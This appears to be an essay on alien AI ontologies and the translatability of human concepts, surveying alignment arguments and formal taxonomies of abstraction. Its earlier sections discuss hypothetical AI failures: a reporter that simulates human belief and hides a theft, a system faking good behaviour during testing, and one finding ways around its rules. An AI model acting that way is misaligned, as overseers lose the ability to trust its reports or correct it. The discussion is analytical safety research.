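Wentworth's post gives a deliberately oversimplified story of what would follow if the natural abstraction hypothesis failed badly. People build AI agents far more powerful than themselves, and human concepts have no faithful translation into the agents' ontology, so designers cannot give the agents human values or even get them to follow instructions reliably. An agent that wanted to keep humans around would keep whatever fitted its own conception of "humans", so it might replace us with something that used fewer resources. Researchers who looked inside the agents would find at best weak correlations with human concepts.

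The exception would be a goal natural enough to translate even into a very alien ontology. Wentworth says Yudkowsky has some hope of this for corrigibility, although Yudkowsky's description of corrigibility as heavily reflective makes the hope look slim. In a world with such alien ontologies, Wentworth would find a 99% probability of doom reasonable. Wentworth gave about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about alien ontologies. That figure covers any deep mismatch, including one between concepts of the same type, so it is not an estimate of the probability that AI systems will use types we lack.

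Wentworth also says the story is oversimplified, because a faithful translation probably would exist. But it would be very long in the AI system's internal language, so designers would need great precision to instil it.

Longer translations take more labels to learn. Suppose the translation of "human" into the system's internal language takes L bits to write. There are 2ᴸ possible descriptions of that length, and a yes-or-no label on a training example can at best rule out half of those remaining. If training isn't biased toward some descriptions over others, it needs at least L well-chosen labels to single out the right one. That is easy for 100 bits but hopeless for a trillion, particularly because people can reliably label only the cases they understand. Real training methods are biased toward some descriptions, which helps if those are the right ones.

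Christiano and colleagues explain how such a preference could favour the wrong ones. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor forecasts what a camera will show, and its reporter answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answers. They hope to get a direct translator, which converts the predictor's variables into human ones and reads off the answer. But they might get a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Both answer every training question correctly. If a thief then replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

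If training favours short rules, it will select the shorter of the human simulator and the direct translator. The human simulator's length depends on the human model of the world, so it stays the same as the predictor grows, but the direct translator can get longer. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator only has to find the diamond and check whether that point is inside the vault. If the predictor instead works with molecules, atoms or quantum fields, the translation needs more and more steps. Eventually the direct translator may become longer than the human simulator, and training will then select the simulator.

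Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this physical example cannot be extended forever, because the physical world has only finite complexity. They do not predict that training will go this way, only that nothing in the method prevents it. But the example shows why a universal set needs a limit on how difficult translation can be. A set that covered every type would be of little use for safety if the translations were too long for training to find.

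### What systems learn from people

The AI systems people build are not a random sample of possible minds. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote about alien motives in 2025 shortly before joining Anthropic, points out that language models begin their training on a vast amount of human writing, so they need concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before later training shapes what they aim at. By contrast, natural selection could not have made early humans care about inclusive genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it.

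Carlsmith adds that researchers often find representations inside AI systems that people can understand, though he warns of serious selection effects in this evidence. He still finds it plausible that AI systems will have quite alien motives.

An AI system may be pushed towards human concepts even without learning from human writing. A commenter on Wentworth's post argues that a system that needs to predict people will probably represent their values fairly explicitly, because treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. The commenter compares this to predicting students' mistakes in a mathematics problem, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer.

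Wentworth's counterexample is an AI system that models the whole world in terms of quantum fields. It could pass a written exam by simulating the examiner as a physical system and choosing marks on the paper that lead to a good grade. It would predict people extremely well without using any of their concepts, and anyone who wanted to give it a human goal would have to specify it in terms of quantum fields. Wentworth does not expect real systems to work like this, and the computation would be far beyond any of them. A realistic system has to summarise, and human concepts are a proven way to summarise people, but there may be other ways. Christiano and colleagues imagine a system that makes long-term predictions about society using alien principles of sociology that don't involve what individual people believe or prefer.

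The commenter who expects AI systems to model human values accepts that the systems may not adopt those values. Yudkowsky similarly doubts that machine learning can reliably point a system at any goal its builders choose, even one with a reasonably short translation. He guesses that this doubt explains more of the disagreement than alien ontologies do. Wentworth replied that he shares the doubt and places his hopes mostly in other methods. If they are right, a universal set of types would not be enough for a guarantee, whether or not it is necessary.

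As a shortcut, another commenter proposes asking the system to run a company in a way that people would accept after long deliberation, with every word taken in the human sense. A system that can predict how people would answer "Does this count as acceptable?" would seem to need no further translation between its abstractions and human ones.

Pessimists reply that this works only while there are real people whose answers the system can predict. Suppose training rewards a system for matching a philosopher's moral judgments. The system might learn to predict what the philosopher thinks, or it might learn to predict the sound waves in one part of the philosopher's study. Both rules give the same answers during training. Once the philosopher has left the study, the second rule still produces an output, but one that has nothing to do with ethics.

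The commenter objects that this is an ordinary failure to generalise, which a system with entirely human concepts could also suffer. That seems correct. However, if a system's ontology is unlike ours, there are more rules of the second sort that it could learn in training, and it is harder for people to notice which one it has learned.

### Communicating without a translation

Cappelen and Dever accept that an AI system's concepts may have no match among ours, but they deny that this would end communication. People could, for example, use a concept of their own that plays a similar role, which they call bridging. "Ouch" expresses pain, while "I am in pain" reports it. These differ in meaning, but someone who took every "ouch" as a report would still understand other people well enough.

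The other option is integration, in which people adopt the alien concept. They could easily do this in a superficial way by defining "gloobish" as whatever feature makes the AI system's red light flash, and then using the word without knowing what the feature is. Making "gloobish" mean the feature itself is harder. People would first need to know what gives the system's signals their meaning, and they might not be able to defer to a machine about the meaning of a word the way they defer to human experts.

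Cappelen and Dever apply this to Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. If an AI system has no concept of harm, designers cannot give it this law as written. But they could look for a concept in the system that depends on facts about human flourishing, or one that plays the same role for the system as the concept of harm plays for us. Cappelen and Dever admit that this search may eventually fail, because some systems might have nothing that plays a comparable role.

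This is a good reason to think people could talk to an AI system whose types differ from theirs, but a weaker reason to think they could safely give it a goal. In conversation, people can notice a misunderstanding and correct it, so an approximate match is often enough. But a system that optimises hard for an approximate match may go wrong, as the museum's system did.

### Rules that tolerate some error

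Carlsmith accepts this worry for one kind of system. If an AI system optimises extremely hard for some long-term outcome and its values are slightly wrong, the result may be worthless by human standards. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on a similar idea in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Carlsmith criticises. But Carlsmith argues that instead of building systems like this, designers should aim for ones that follow instructions safely. He thinks it matters more that those systems refuse dangerous options, such as deceiving their overseers or resisting shutdown, than that they want what we want.

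Carlsmith compares a system motivated by honesty with one motivated by "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training. Suppose the first system is safe because it refuses to lie even when lying would gain it power. The second may be safe too, as long as the two concepts also agree in the dangerous situations it meets. People's concepts of honesty also differ somewhat in strange hypothetical cases, but this does not usually lead us to expect betrayal.

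The argument depends on how the system uses the concept. A rule against lying requires the system to sort the available options into acceptable and unacceptable ones, not to search for the most honest action imaginable. Carlsmith's analogy is that recognising a cat in an unusual photograph takes a less exact concept of a cat than producing the most catlike image possible. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no person would, but they can still be reliable enough to use.

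In the museum example, the system cannot represent the painting's history, but it could follow a rule against taking the canvas off the wall, because the removal is visible while it happens. The system itself would then never swap the painting. The rule is crude, since it also stops the system from sending the painting for cleaning or saving it from a fire. And a system still optimizing for lower upkeep costs might leave a door unlocked for somebody else to make the swap.

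Carlsmith considers this last possibility, that a system finds a way around its rules, one of the two biggest problems for his approach. The other is giving the rules the right weight. If they have too little weight, the system breaks them whenever the reward is large enough, and if they have too much, it becomes too cautious to be useful. Both problems would arise even if the system shared our concepts exactly.

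Carlsmith argues that nobody has shown corrigibility to be fragile in the way that values are often thought to be. That would require showing that a slightly different set of rules, which leads to identical behaviour in training, would probably lead to a catastrophic pursuit of power in the real world. This is a fair challenge to the premise that every part of a goal needs a faithful translation, but it does not establish that corrigibility is robust. Carlsmith concedes that alien concepts make a system's behaviour harder to predict, that a change of ontology could shift what counts as "lying", and that an alien motive could lead a system to fake good behaviour during testing. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AI systems that are smarter than people and have alien motives, and he wants researchers to find an alternative quickly.

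### Covering one system at a time

The last premise, that nobody can know beforehand which types a system will use, is most plausible before training. After training, designers can examine the actual system. Carlsmith suggests that they increase a system's capabilities only while it has no dangerous options, then test it thoroughly at that fixed capability level before giving it more freedom. They would then need to understand only that system rather than every possible mind.

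Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligent system would constantly face situations radically unlike its training because it would have more options. Carlsmith thinks this could happen but need not. The system's ontology may also change after the tests. XLab worries that a system with useful safety properties might later stop believing that human beings exist, and then do something catastrophic. It considers "locking" the ontology to prevent this, but asks whether a system that cannot form new concepts could still learn well. If locking is impractical, designers would have to repeat the examination whenever the ontology changed substantially.

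If people give up the demand for a guarantee, a weaker requirement remains. Let D be the options that a particular system will actually face, K the options that would be catastrophic, and R the options that the system rejects. The requirement is

K ∩ D ⊆ R.

In words, the system must reject every catastrophic option it actually faces. This is much less demanding than the condition for a goal to be expressible, which covers every pair of possible histories and every difference in value between them. The system can also reject some harmless options, which makes it less useful but no less safe.

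A missing type can still make the requirement impossible to meet in practice. A system whose abstractions don't distinguish a catastrophic option from a harmless one can reject both if it rarely needs the harmless one. If it needs the harmless one every day, rejecting both makes it useless and accepting both makes it unsafe, until its designers supply the missing distinction.

Designers also cannot list D in full, and they may not recognise every member of K when the system is more capable than they are. So they need to find the concepts the system uses to reject options, and gather evidence that these concepts will keep matching ours in untested cases. To do this, they need a set of types that covers the system they have built, which they could have even if no universal set exists.

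## How abstractions have been classified so far

Designers who want a set of types that covers their own system could start from existing classifications. Database designers, logicians, psychologists and reinforcement learning researchers have all sorted abstractions into types, though mostly for purposes other than comparing minds. They also mean different things by "abstraction". According to *Computational Abstraction*, even computer scientists probably use the word in more than one sense. Hampton (2003), in *Abstraction and context in concept representation*, gives a similar warning for psychology. "Loyalty" is an abstract noun because it refers to nothing we can see or touch, whereas an abstract painting consists only of visible shapes and colours.

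### By operation

Some taxonomies divide abstractions by what a person does to the details. Smith and Smith (1977), in *Data base Abstractions*, describe two operations that database designers need. Aggregation turns a relationship between several things into one new thing. For example, a person, a hotel and a date make a reservation, and a clerk can think about the reservation without recalling the room number. Generalisation turns a set of similar things into one generic thing. For example, a firm can treat everyone it employs as "employee" and ignore their names, ages and jobs. The generic thing can have properties that no individual has, such as the average pay rate of truckers.

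Later data modellers distinguished two more operations, classification and association. Classification places an individual under a class, such as Fido under "dog". Generalisation then covers only relations between classes, such as "dog" and "animal". Association treats the members of a group as a single object, such as a crew, with its own properties, such as size.

Lorenza Saitta and Jean-Daniel Zucker, who developed a general model of abstraction for AI, classify abstractions by the same principle as Smith and Smith but have a different list. Their operators hide elements of a description, treat different elements as equal, arrange elements in a hierarchy, or combine them into composites. Combining is close to aggregation, but hiding has no counterpart in Smith and Smith's pair because they define every abstraction as a model that leaves out some details.

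### By what stays provable

Giunchiglia and Walsh (1992), in *A theory of abstraction*, classify abstractions by their effect on proofs. They represent a problem as a formal system, which consists of a language, some axioms and some rules of inference. An abstraction is then a computable function f that turns every sentence x of the original system into a sentence f(x) of another, usually simpler, system. They define three types:

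- A theorem-constant abstraction makes f(x) provable exactly when x is provable.
- A theorem-decreasing abstraction guarantees that if f(x) is provable, so is x, but it may lose some theorems.
- A theorem-increasing abstraction guarantees that if x is provable, so is f(x), but it may add some theorems.

An abstraction can lose theorems by deleting an axiom or gain them by adding one. If the abstraction is theorem-decreasing, any sentence with a proof in the simple system also has one in the original system. If it is theorem-increasing, a proof in the simple system is only a hint that the original has one. But if the simple system has no proof, the original has none either, so a program can stop trying to prove that sentence.

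Giunchiglia and Walsh think that theorem-increasing abstractions best suit the common method of outlining a solution first and filling in the details later. Someone going from Trento to Edinburgh might plan the flights from Milan via London before working out how to get to Milan airport. But these abstractions can create contradictions. Suppose the axioms are that a traffic light is red and that it is not green. If the abstraction replaces both colours with "lit", the axioms become "the light is lit" and "the light is not lit". In classical logic, anything follows from this contradiction.

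The three types also leave out some abstractions. Giunchiglia and Walsh mention gazing, which helps a program decide when to unfold definitions in set theory and preserves provability in neither direction. They say the same of analogies in general, since people accept very loose connections between the two things they compare.

### By what stays optimal

Li, Walsh and Littman published a taxonomy of five types of state abstraction for reinforcement learning in 2006. Each abstraction φ sorts the states of an environment into groups, and an agent using it cannot tell apart two states in the same group. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, restates the five types and the main results.

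In the definitions below, a policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Qπ(s, a) is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less, that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows π. Q*(s, a) is the same quantity if the agent acts optimally after a. R is the immediate reward, and P(G | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s into group G.

| Type | Condition for s₁ and s₂ to share a group | Result of Q-learning |
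|---|---|---|
| φ_model | R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and P(G \| s₁, a) = P(G \| s₂, a) for every a and G | Converges, optimal |
| φ_Qπ | Qπ(s₁, a) = Qπ(s₂, a) for every a and π | Converges, optimal |
| φ_Q* | Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every a | Converges, optimal |
| φ_a* | One action is best throughout the group and has the same Q* in s₁ and s₂ | May not converge, but the resulting policy is optimal |
| φ_π* | One action is best throughout the group | Can converge to a suboptimal policy |

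The table runs from fine to coarse. Each condition is stricter than the one below it, so φ_model permits the fewest mergers and φ_π* the most. However, *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) shows that the top condition doesn't guarantee the next one if an agent's policy depends on irrelevant noise. For example, two rooms that differ only in their wallpaper may work identically, but an agent that turns left wherever the wallpaper is blue will do better in one than in the other. "Every policy" therefore has to mean every policy that treats the members of a group alike.

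Q-learning is a standard method in which an agent estimates Q* by trial and error. It can fail to settle under φ_a* because a group may contain states in which a poor action is bad to different degrees. The estimate for that action then depends on which of those states the agent visits, and the mix of states it visits changes as it learns. Under φ_π*, a group can contain states with very different values, so the agent may misjudge the actions that lead to that group. Planning with a known model can also fail under φ_π*, but it gives an optimal policy under the other four types.

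Walsh and colleagues illustrate the differences with a grid in which the agent has a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. The agent can raise the colour or the counter at a loss of reward, but neither helps it reach the goal. The size of the loss from raising the colour depends on the current colour, so φ_Q* must keep the colour as well as the position. φ_a* keeps only the position, since the best action never involves the colour. φ_π* keeps only the horizontal position, and planning with that alone produces a suboptimal policy.

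David Abel's doctoral thesis contains the nearest thing to a formal definition of "abstraction type". In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a type is the collection of all abstractions φ that satisfy

φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) ⇒ p(s₁, s₂),

where p is a fixed test on pairs of states, such as having the same best action. This covers the five types above and many more. But any test at all defines a type, so the definition is a way of producing types and not a list of them.

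Under Abel's definition, two agents can also share a type and still group states differently. For example, if the test is that values differ by at most 0.1, and three states have values of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the middle state can join either neighbour, but all three cannot form one group. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, future rewards are discounted by a factor γ, and Q* values within a group differ by at most ε, using such an approximate type loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in total discounted reward. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the maximum loss is 2, out of a highest possible total of 10.

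### By causal fidelity

A causal model describes what happens when someone intervenes, that is, forces a variable to take a certain value. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, ask when a simple causal model is an abstraction of a detailed one. Let τ turn each detailed state into a simple state, and let ω turn each detailed intervention into a simple one. If L(i) is the state that intervention i produces in the detailed model, and H is the simple model, the basic requirement is

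τ(L(i)) = H(ω(i)).

In words, intervening in the detailed model and then summarising must give the same answer as summarising the intervention and using the simple model.

This is more demanding than prediction. Suppose each milligram of drug A raises a patient's blood pressure by one unit, each milligram of drug B lowers it by one unit, and the patient always takes twice as much A as B. The total dose then predicts the effect perfectly. At 30 mg, the patient takes 20 mg of A and 10 mg of B, and blood pressure rises by 10 units. But "set the total dose to 20 mg" has no definite effect, because 20 mg of A raises blood pressure by 20 units and 20 mg of B lowers it by 20. The total dose is therefore a good summary for observing this patient, but not for changing the prescription.

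Beckers and Halpern found that an earlier definition, exact transformation, was too loose, because two unrelated models could each be an exact transformation of the other. They proposed a series of stricter definitions. The strictest is constructive abstraction, which *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates. Constructive abstraction sorts the detailed variables into separate clusters, and each simple variable summarises one cluster. For example, a household's income depends only on the wages of its own members.

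Strong abstraction is a looser definition that doesn't require clusters. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that strong abstractions are also constructive, given a few minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes strong abstractions that are not constructive, so requiring clusters excludes some strong abstractions.

### By mental role and by format

In *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends*, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou distinguishes six senses of abstraction: knowledge of categories, the ability to generalise, summary representations, schematic representations (such as a stick figure, which keeps only a few critical features), flexible representations, and abstract concepts such as "truth". These senses overlap. A person's concept of a chair can involve a category, a summary and an ability to generalise at once, although "chair"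 is not an abstract concept.

Hampton instead describes three levels, each adding to the last. At the lowest level, a mind stores what is relevant and discards the rest. A pigeon that gets food for pecking a red key will also peck keys of similar colours, having learned that colour matters. At the next level, a mind represents a type of thing as well as its instances. A physician may group patients only because they all have headaches, night sweats and no appetite. If the physician then supposes that the patients share an unknown cause, such as an infection, the group becomes a type. At the highest level, a mind organises its types in a framework that determines which questions make sense, such as how old a car is, and which do not, such as what it believes.

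Some apparent divisions in psychology are not differences of type. Some models of concepts store individual examples, while others store only an average called a prototype. Hampton points out that a simple neural network can do either, depending on the width of its middle layer. A wide layer has room for individual examples, while a narrow one forces the network to merge them.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, divides abstraction into two types by format. Value-centred abstraction means comparing things by their distance in a continuous space, as when someone recognises a familiar face from a new angle. Program-centred abstraction means looking for an exact match between discrete structures, as when a programmer notices that two procedures perform the same steps on different data and writes one general procedure to replace both.

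### One city map in six taxonomies

A printed city map might show streets, bridges and named districts but omit footpaths, one-way signs and individual houses. If its abstractions are classified by operation, the map hides footpaths, aggregates houses into districts, and generalises by using one symbol for all churches. Cartographers have their own lists of such operations. *An algorithmic approach to detect generalization in sketch maps* uses nine, and distinguishes an operation, which is a desired change, from the algorithm that carries it out. By the same reasoning, two systems could share a type of abstraction but compute it differently.

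We can classify the map by what stays provable, using statements of the form "there is a permitted route from here to there". If the map omits footpaths, we can no longer prove some true statements about walking, and if it omits one-way signs, we can prove some false ones about driving. Both omissions are cases of hiding, but they have opposite effects. Different operations can also have the same effect. Aggregating the two banks of a canal into one district adds routes that don't exist, just as omitting one-way signs does.

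Whether the map preserves optimal behaviour depends on who is using it. Leaving out footpaths doesn't change a driver's best route, even though it removes true statements about walking. Leaving out a one-way sign might make the route that looks best on the map unusable. A driver going to the station could simplify the map further by grouping all the points from which the best move is north. Since these points are at different distances from the station, the grouping satisfies φ_π* but not the stricter conditions.

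Causal fidelity is how well the map predicts the effects of a change, such as the city closing a bridge. If the map shows no other crossing, it implies that nobody can get across, which is right for drivers but wrong for walkers if there is an unmarked footbridge nearby. Colouring the streets by their usual traffic would help predict traffic on an ordinary day, but not where cars will go when the bridge closes.

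The map reaches the first two of Hampton's levels. It leaves out irrelevant detail, and its legend defines "bridge" as a type, with the particular bridges on the map as instances. It would reach the third level only if the legend also organised its types, for example by listing streets and bridges under "transport" and churches under "buildings". In Chollet's terms, the distances on the paper are value-centred, and the network of connections is program-centred. A metro diagram often distorts the distances but keeps the connections.

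The same map therefore has a different label in each taxonomy. The labels are compatible because each taxonomy divides abstractions along a different axis, but the axes are not entirely independent. For example, φ_model resembles causal abstraction with the agent's actions as the interventions, since both require the simple model to predict the effects of actions correctly.

The philosophers Sergio Martínez and Xiang Huang argued in 2011 that different types of abstraction should be judged by different epistemic criteria, so no single standard determines whether an abstraction is correct. The city map fits their view, since a driver and a walker can disagree about whether it is a good map without either being wrong. Their argument is a reason to keep several taxonomies, but it doesn't show that the types could never fit into one larger scheme.

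### What each taxonomy implies for a mismatch

A system that lacks one operation can be unable to represent a goal even if it has plenty of data. Suppose Ann and Ben stay at different hotels on Monday night, one at the Grand and the other at the Plaza, and swap on Tuesday night. A booking system without aggregation cannot combine a guest, a hotel and a night into one object. It records only pairs: which guests stay at which hotels, which guests stay on which nights, and which hotels are occupied on which nights. These records are identical whether Ann starts at the Grand or at the Plaza, so the system cannot represent the goal of honouring each reservation.

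When a system relies on proofs, the danger of a mismatch depends on whether its abstraction loses or adds theorems. Suppose a system may act only after proving that an action is safe. Losing theorems will make it reject some safe actions, which is inconvenient, but adding theorems may let it prove that a harmful action is safe. The risks are reversed for a system that may do anything it has not proved harmful. One possible safeguard is to describe a concept by both its sufficient and its necessary conditions, as in the logic of abstraction developed in *Bridge and Bound* (2025). For example, breaking someone's leg is sufficient for harm, and affecting someone is arguably necessary for it. A cautious system could treat any action that meets a necessary condition but no sufficient one as possibly harmful and ask a person about it.

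In the Li, Walsh and Littman scheme, a change of reward alone can cause a mismatch. Suppose a robot finds a parcel that belongs to either Ann or Ben and puts it in one of their lockers, which ends the task. A tidiness reward is 1 for either locker, while an ownership reward is 1 only for the owner's locker.

| State | Action | Tidiness reward | Ownership reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's parcel | Ann's locker | 1 | 1 |
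| Ann's parcel | Ben's locker | 1 | 0 |
| Ben's parcel | Ann's locker | 1 | 0 |
| Ben's parcel | Ben's locker | 1 | 1 |

Under the tidiness reward, every action has the same reward and the same outcome in both states, so even φ_model, the finest of the five types, can merge them. But no action is best in both states under the ownership reward, so even φ_π*, the coarsest type, must keep them apart. If the robot learned to merge the states while tidying, it cannot make its choice depend on the owner when it later receives the ownership reward. When the parcel is equally likely to be Ann's or Ben's, the robot will be right half the time on average, whatever it does. More practice will not help unless the abstraction changes, because the ownership reward fails the expressibility condition for the merged states.

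Walsh and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They train on a sample of tasks and keep every feature that matters in at least one of them, so a single task involving ownership would preserve the distinction between Ann's parcel and Ben's. But their guarantees assume a large sample of tasks from the same source as the later ones, and they note that the method may fail when the new task is rare. The method protects the distinctions that designers thought to include in training, which may not be all the ones people care about.

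A mismatch in causal fidelity makes a system misjudge the effects of its actions. Suppose someone asks a system to lower the blood pressure of the patient who takes drugs A and B. If the system has only the total dose, it might stop drug B, because lower totals have always gone with lower blood pressure. Stopping B cuts the total from 30 mg to 20 mg, so the system predicts that the drugs' effect on blood pressure will shrink from 10 units to about 7, but the effect doubles to 20.

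Hampton's levels imply a similar problem for the physician. A system that groups patients only by symptoms may count them as cured once painkillers and sleeping tablets have hidden the symptoms, even though the infection remains. An example of a difference in format is how systems treat "Ann owes Ben £10" and "Ben owes Ann £10". Because the two statements use the same words and describe similar situations, a system that relies on overall likeness may treat them as nearly the same, while one that represents each person's role will treat them as opposite obligations.

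### Completeness and evidence from trained networks

None of these taxonomies includes a proof that it covers every abstraction a capable mind could use. Walsh and colleagues call the 2006 work's list of techniques exhaustive, but they mean techniques that researchers had already proposed. Giunchiglia and Walsh likewise set out to cover most previous work. Their scheme could easily cover every abstraction if it had a fourth type for those that preserve provability in neither direction, but designers would learn almost nothing about how to translate an abstraction from knowing it was of that type.

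These taxonomies may also all leave some axes implicit. *public static what is abstraction* contrasts abstractions that reduce everything to one summary with those that keep some of the original structure. Temperature summarizes a whole box of gas in a single number, while a city map keeps the city's rough layout. This distinction could matter for translation, since two descriptions are easier to match part by part when both keep some structure.

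It is also unclear whether trained networks use abstractions that fall into these classes. Researchers use causal abstraction to test hypotheses about particular computations in a network, but a successful test does not classify everything else the network represents. Some evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where Luo and colleagues compared five methods that train a network to give similar representations to situations with similar rewards and consequences. They measured how well each network ignored distracting noise of various kinds across 370 task configurations. Training for this similarity added little when they isolated its effect, and some simpler methods did surprisingly well without it. So even when a network was trained towards a chosen class of abstraction, it is not clear that this training explains its success. Luo and colleagues could measure that success only because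 they had added the noise themselves and knew which information was irrelevant. Nobody knows this in general for a system trained on human writing.

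## Whether a complete classification is possible

A classification of abstractions could be complete in several ways. It could list every abstraction of one format, which is the form an abstraction takes, such as a sorting into groups or a computer program. It could supply a single format that can express abstractions of every other format. It could also be privileged, meaning that it alone divides abstractions correctly. The pessimist's universal set needs only a format that can express the others in a practical way. It doesn't need to list every abstraction, and other sets could be equally good.

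### Listing the ways to group things

An abstraction that sorts things into groups and ignores the differences within each group is a partition. A bat, a dog and an eagle can be partitioned in five ways: all together, all apart, or any one apart from the other two. Yu, Mineyev and Varshney (2018) use these animals in *A Group-Theoretic Approach to Computational Abstraction* to show that more than one partition can make sense. The bat belongs with the dog if we care about which animals are mammals, and with the eagle if we care about which can fly.

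The number of partitions of n things is the nth Bell number, which grows very fast. One way to count the partitions of four things is to pick one thing and consider how many of the other three share its group. If none does, the other three have 5 partitions. If one does, there are 3 ways to choose it and 2 partitions of the remaining pair, which makes 6. If two do, there are 3 ways to choose them, and if all three do, there is 1 partition. The total is 5 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 15. Ten things have 115,975 partitions, and thirteen have more than 27 million.

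The list for any finite set is finite, but it soon becomes too long to use. A camera with ten pixels, each black or white, can take 1,024 different pictures, and there are about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ ways to sort those pictures into just two groups.

Partitions also have an order, since we can often turn one into another by merging groups. Any two partitions have a coarsest common refinement, which separates two items exactly when at least one of the partitions does, and a finest common coarsening, the most detailed partition we can reach from both by merging groups. Mathematicians call an ordered collection with these two properties a lattice.

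The lattice determines which goals two minds can share. Suppose one mind distinguishes only mammals from other animals, and another distinguishes only animals that fly from animals that don't. Both can tell a dog from an eagle. But the first mind can only express goals that value a bat and a dog equally, and the second can only express goals that value a bat and an eagle equally. A goal that both can express must therefore value all three equally. If the first mind tried to teach its preference for mammals by pointing at the dog and the eagle, the second might instead learn to prefer animals that don't fly, and would then value the bat less than the dog.

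A mind that used the coarsest common refinement could express every goal that either of these minds can. At the limit, the finest partition can express any goal, but it is universal only in a trivial sense, because it discards no distinctions.

Yu and colleagues look for a smaller and more orderly part of the lattice. They start from symmetries, which are reversible transformations such as sliding, turning or scaling a shape. Two things belong to the same group if an allowed transformation changes one into the other. If sliding and turning are allowed, two polygons belong to the same group when one can be moved to fit exactly on top of the other. Adding scaling puts large and small polygons of the same shape in one group. Allowing more transformations never makes the partition finer.

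Musical notes show how such partitions combine. On an endless keyboard, shifts of four semitones sort the notes into four groups, and shifts of six semitones sort them into six. If both shifts are allowed, going up six and down four gives a shift of two, so only two groups remain. Yu and colleagues prove that the result is always the finest common coarsening of the two original partitions. A program can therefore build new abstractions from ones it already has without working out all the combined symmetries.

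However, symmetry alone does not exclude any partition, because Yu and colleagues also prove that every partition comes from some collection of symmetries. For example, we can group the bat with the eagle by counting a swap of those two animals as a symmetry. The list only gets shorter when someone decides which symmetries to allow, for example by starting from a few basic transformations and combining them. This is a good way to list abstractions systematically within a chosen class, but another mind might choose a different class.

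A full list of partitions would also fail to separate the types. Someone can sort a stack of dog photographs by breed or by individual dog. Both are partitions of the same photographs, although the first groups by likeness and the second tracks individuals through time. Partitions lose some information about format too. Grouping the states of a gas by temperature gives a partition, but the partition alone does not record that 20 °C is closer to 21 °C than to 90 °C.

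### Why some lists can never be finished

If there are infinitely many things to classify, even an endless list can be incomplete. Number all possible inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, which works for anything a computer can store as a file. Let a classifier be a program that stops and answers "yes" or "no" for every input. Now suppose that a program could print an endless list c₀, c₁, c₂, … that contained all the classifiers and nothing else. We could then write a classifier d that runs cₙ on input n and gives the opposite answer:

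d(n) = "yes" if cₙ(n) = "no", and d(n) = "no" if cₙ(n) = "yes".

Every cₙ stops, so d stops too and is therefore a classifier. But d disagrees with each cₙ about input n, so it is missing from the list, which contradicts the assumption that the list was complete. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the same diagonal argument for functions on whole numbers.

We can get a complete list by dropping the requirement that every program stops. A computer can list all programs, including every classifier, but the list will also contain programs that run forever on some inputs. No general method can remove them, because the remaining programs would form the list that the diagonal argument rules out.

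This result applies to single abstractions and does not rule out a complete set of types. No list contains all the real numbers, yet every real number is positive, negative or zero. Likewise, a short list of types could cover every classifier even though no list contains every classifier. Real AI systems also have finite memory and accept inputs of limited size, so the number of ways they could classify those inputs is finite, though enormous.

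In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument against the idea of a universal method for learning from experience. Given any computable method for predicting the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, we can construct a sequence by always choosing a digit to which the method gave a probability of at most one half. A program can generate this sequence, so its pattern is computable, but the method never learns to predict it. Therefore, as Sterkenburg explains, no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern.

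This gives the pessimist some evidence that any mind will miss patterns that another mind could learn. But the sequence is tailored to defeat one particular method, and nothing suggests that the patterns that matter in the world are like that. A mind can also fail to learn a pattern even when it has the type of abstraction needed to represent it.

### One format for all the others

A universal machine, a computer that can run any program given enough time and memory, needs only a few basic operations. The lambda calculus, a minimal programming language from the 1930s, has only variables, a way to define functions and a way to apply them, yet it can express every computable function. If we count these as abstraction types, a universal set of types exists and is tiny.

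The length of a translation also has a limit. Let K_U(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a universal machine U print x, where x could be a complete written rule for applying a concept. This length is the Kolmogorov complexity of x. By the invariance theorem, for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every x.

The proof relies on the fact that U can run any program, including an interpreter that makes it behave like V. If we put this interpreter in front of V's shortest program for x, U will print x. The constant c is the length of the interpreter, so it depends on the two machines but not on x.

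Suppose the interpreter takes a million bits and a rule takes 500 bits on V. The rule then has a translation for U of at most 1,000,500 bits. That is very long for a single rule, but a thousand such rules can share one interpreter, so together they need only about 1.5 million bits. This favours translating a whole ontology over one concept at a time. Someone still has to write the interpreter, which requires knowing how V works, and people do not know this about an alien ontology.

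There is also no upper limit on c across all pairs of machines. For any rule, however long, an engineer could design a universal machine that has the rule built in and prints it when it receives a single bit. A concept that is basic for one mind can therefore be arbitrarily long for another. If each label provides one bit, a learner with no helpful bias could need a million labels to acquire its first 500-bit rule.

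The theorem also does not account for running time. A program of a few pages can define the best move in any chess position as the one found by searching every possible continuation to the end of the game, but no computer could finish the search. Similarly, a program that translates "tree" into quantum fields might be fairly short but have to simulate a forest particle by particle.

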